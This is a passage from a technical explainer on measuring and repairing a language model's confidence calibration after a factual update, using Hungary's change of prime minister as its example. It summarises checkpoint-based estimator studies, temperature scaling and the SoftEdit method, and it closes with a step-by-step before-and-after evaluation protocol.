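Without the adjustment, a perfectly calibrated estimator could fail. If both checkpoints are right 80% of the time, independently, then 0.8 is the correct confidence for every answer. But because of how the contrast set is chosen, each checkpoint is right only half the time within it. The formula changes both confidences from 0.8 to 0.5. Two checkpoints of one model aren't independent, but Wang and colleagues got similar results when they fitted the adjustment to data.

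They tested Marin 8B and two sizes of Olmo 3, which all have public checkpoints from their original training. The table shows the AUC for Marin 8B on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Self-consistency measures how much of the model's probability goes to answers with the same meaning. The trained estimators are LoRA corrections that make the model rate its own answer from 0 to 9. One was trained only on earlier checkpoints, while the other, called the oracle, was trained on the test's checkpoints but on different questions.

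| Source of confidence | All questions | Contrast set |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that later checkpoints are right | 0.549 | 0.735 |
| Self-consistency | 0.886 | 0.760 |
| Estimator trained on earlier checkpoints | 0.834 | 0.759 |
| Oracle | 0.890 | 0.825 |

Self-consistency almost matches the oracle on all questions but falls well short of it on the contrast set. Its score of 0.760 is only 0.025 above the 0.735 in the top row, which comes from always trusting the later checkpoint without looking at the question or the answer. That simple rule scores well because later checkpoints are usually better.

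Wang and colleagues therefore also report a measure that gives equal weight to the questions on which the model improved and those on which it got worse. With this measure converted to a percentage and ties counted as half, self-consistency gave the correct answer higher confidence in 67% of pairs, the estimator trained on earlier checkpoints in 70%, and the oracle in 73%. Always trusting the later checkpoint gives 50%. So these methods respond to changes in the model's knowledge, but even the oracle is often wrong about them.

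Wang and colleagues tested a deliberately bad method that reused an earlier checkpoint's confidence in its own answers for later checkpoints, regardless of what those had learned or answered. On TriviaQA, another quiz dataset, the copied self-consistency scores had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.85 across all questions, depending on the model, but only 0.50, no better than chance, on the contrast sets. Developers who check only the overall results could therefore reuse outdated confidence scores without noticing a problem.

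Using another model as the judge helps only if that model can answer enough of the questions correctly. An estimator built on Qwen3-8B did about as well as the oracle on the contrast sets of Olmo 3 7B, but worse on those of Marin 8B and Olmo 3 32B, where Qwen3-8B could answer fewer of the questions. A judge whose training data ends before a new prime minister takes office would presumably have the same problem.

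These changes in knowledge came from ordinary training on enormous amounts of text, and the correct answers to the quiz questions stayed the same. But after a change of office, both versions of the model may answer "Orbán" even though that answer is now wrong. A contrast set for updates should therefore score both versions against the current answers. Wang and colleagues didn't test edited models, so it is an inference that estimators would have similar trouble after an edit.

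### Rescaling the confidence

The easiest repair is to correct the model's confidence without changing its answers. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides all the model's log-odds by one constant, chosen so that average confidence matches accuracy on a test set.

Correcting confidence with a single constant is risky after an update. Suppose a model gives its answers on updated facts a confidence of 0.55 but is right 69% of the time, and only two answers are possible. Raising 0.55 to 0.69 means multiplying the log-odds by about 4. The same correction would raise the model's confidence in an unrelated fact from a well-calibrated 0.90 to 0.9998. If the model still prefers the old answer, Orbán, with a confidence of 0.60 when the question is worded a certain way, the correction raises its confidence in that wrong answer to 0.83.

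The developer could fit the constant on updated facts and apply it only to questions about them. The system would then have to recognise which questions concern updated facts, even indirectly. This correction should reduce the average underconfidence that Hasegawa and colleagues measured, though they suggested studying temperature scaling and didn't test it. An alternative is to predict how soon each fact will expire. This doesn't need a list of changes, and it improved calibration in the earlier work on outdated facts.

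Rescaling also can't change which of two answers leads or which decisions rank as most confident. It would leave Orbán ahead of Magyar. It also wouldn't repair the harm Anand measured, because multiplying every margin by the same number leaves the AURC unchanged.

### Training estimators on several checkpoints

Wang and colleagues tried to keep estimators working across model updates by training each one on several checkpoints instead of one. They reasoned that a pattern present in several versions is more likely to persist in the next. Results on TriviaQA's contrast sets were mixed for estimators trained only on earlier checkpoints.

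| Model | AUC, trained on one checkpoint | AUC, trained on several |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.750 | 0.748 |
| Marin 8B | 0.642 | 0.806 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.673 | 0.688 |

The method helped Marin a lot and the other two models very little. For Marin, even 0.806 is not much better than the 0.783 from always trusting the later checkpoint on this dataset. Training the oracle on several checkpoints also improved it slightly in all three models.

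Estimators also transfer better to later versions of a model than to earlier ones. An estimator trained on Olmo 3 7B when the model was 10% of the way through its training had an AUC of 0.870 on the finished model, close to the 0.885 of an estimator trained on the finished model itself. In the opposite direction, an estimator trained on the finished model had an AUC of only 0.671 on the early version. This is encouraging for developers, who need old estimators to work on new models and rarely the reverse. However, these AUCs are for all questions, and even copied confidences pass that test.

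The advantage of training on the current checkpoints also mostly disappeared on biomedical questions, which the estimators hadn't seen in training. A developer who retrains an estimator after an update should therefore use questions about changed offices rather than assume that general trivia will work.

### Editing the model towards a chosen confidence

Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026), in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, change the model's probabilities directly. Their method, SoftEdit, sets target probabilities for several answers, such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, whereas ordinary editing targets one correct answer.

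1. Collect several plausible answers to a question and the share of people who gave each.
2. Train a small correction to the model's last layer so that the first token of each answer gets the right probability and the rest of the answer follows reliably.
3. Add terms to the loss that help the probabilities carry over to reworded questions while letting them change when a question really calls for a different answer.
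4. Store the correction separately, and apply it only when a new question is similar enough to the edited one.

The researchers tested language models on ProtoQA, a set of everyday questions that people answer differently. They scored how well the model's probabilities matched people's answers, from 0 to 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, SoftEdit raised this score from 0.04 to 0.95 on the edited questions. The score rose from 0.04 to 0.72 on reworded questions and from 0.07 to 0.47 on related questions that should have different probabilities.

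These are large improvements, but with this method Llama kept its original answer on only 76% of unrelated questions. That is better than the 25% it kept with ordinary fine-tuning, but a developer who updates one office would not accept changed answers to a quarter of unrelated questions.

Qiu and colleagues also tested temperature scaling and two other general recalibration methods, and found that none of them improved performance. Their explanation, which matches the example above, is that different questions need different corrections and that changing the temperature can't put wrongly ranked answers in the right order.

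Qiu and colleagues tested SoftEdit on questions with several acceptable answers, but the question of who is Hungary's prime minister has only one. The target therefore gives that answer a probability of 1, and the task becomes ordinary editing. Setting the target at 0.6 for Magyar and 0.4 for Orbán would train the model to express uncertainty about a fact that is certain. The method might be more useful while an election result is disputed, or when a developer has only weak evidence that an office has changed hands, but they didn't test such cases.

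Neither SoftEdit nor training on several checkpoints has been shown to restore a model's judgement about conflicting documents. If an update damages that judgement, the safest response is to undo the update. This is a good reason to wait before merging a LoRA correction into the weights, since it is easier to remove while it is still separate.

### A measurement protocol for before and after an update

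The developer should prepare the tests before changing the model, because some comparisons need the old model's answers.

1. **Write four sets of questions.** One covers the facts in the update, with the kinds of question on the test sheet for Hungary. Another covers facts that changed recently but aren't in the update. A third covers facts that haven't changed, and the fourth pairs unchanged facts with documents, some correct, some outdated and some false. None of the wordings should appear in the training text.
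2. **Record the old model's results.** For each question, save the answer, the probabilities of the old and new answers if they are available, the agreement among repeated samples, and the confidence the model states in words. Score the answers against what is true now.
3. **Update a copy and repeat the test.** Keep the prompts, sampling temperature and software the same. Run the unchanged model a second time as well, to see how much the results vary by chance.
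4. **Report each set separately.** Give accuracy, average confidence minus accuracy, ECE and AUC. For updated facts, also count confident old answers, such as every "Orbán" above 0.8 on a present-tense question. An average can hide these if the correct answers are underconfident.
5. **Compare the questions on which the model changed.** Collect those that only the old model or only the new one got right, and check how often the correct answer had the higher confidence. Report improvements and losses separately, so that an estimator can't score well just by trusting the newer model.
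6. **Draw the risk-coverage curve for the questions with documents.** Look especially at the error rate in the most confident quarter, since those are the answers that a system would give without asking a person.
7. **Check for general damage.** Measure perplexity on ordinary text and accuracy on a broad test. If there will be many updates, apply them in at least three different orders.
8. **Fit any repair on half of the changed facts and test it on the other half.** Divide them by fact, so that two wordings of the same question don't end up on both sides. Then run the tests on unchanged facts again, in case the repair has made the model overconfident there.

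The sets need to be large enough to detect the changes that matter. With 100 independent questions and an accuracy of 69%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so a drop of 5 points could easily be chance. With 400 questions, the standard error is 2.3 points. Ten wordings of one question don't count as ten independent questions, because the model tends to get them right or wrong together. Small sets also inflate the measured ECE, since chance alone moves each group's accuracy away from its confidence.

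A developer who updates only the prime minister of Hungary can't usefully measure ECE for that one fact. It is better to list the probabilities of "Magyar" and "Orbán" under every wording and date, and to use the larger sets to find out what else the update changed.
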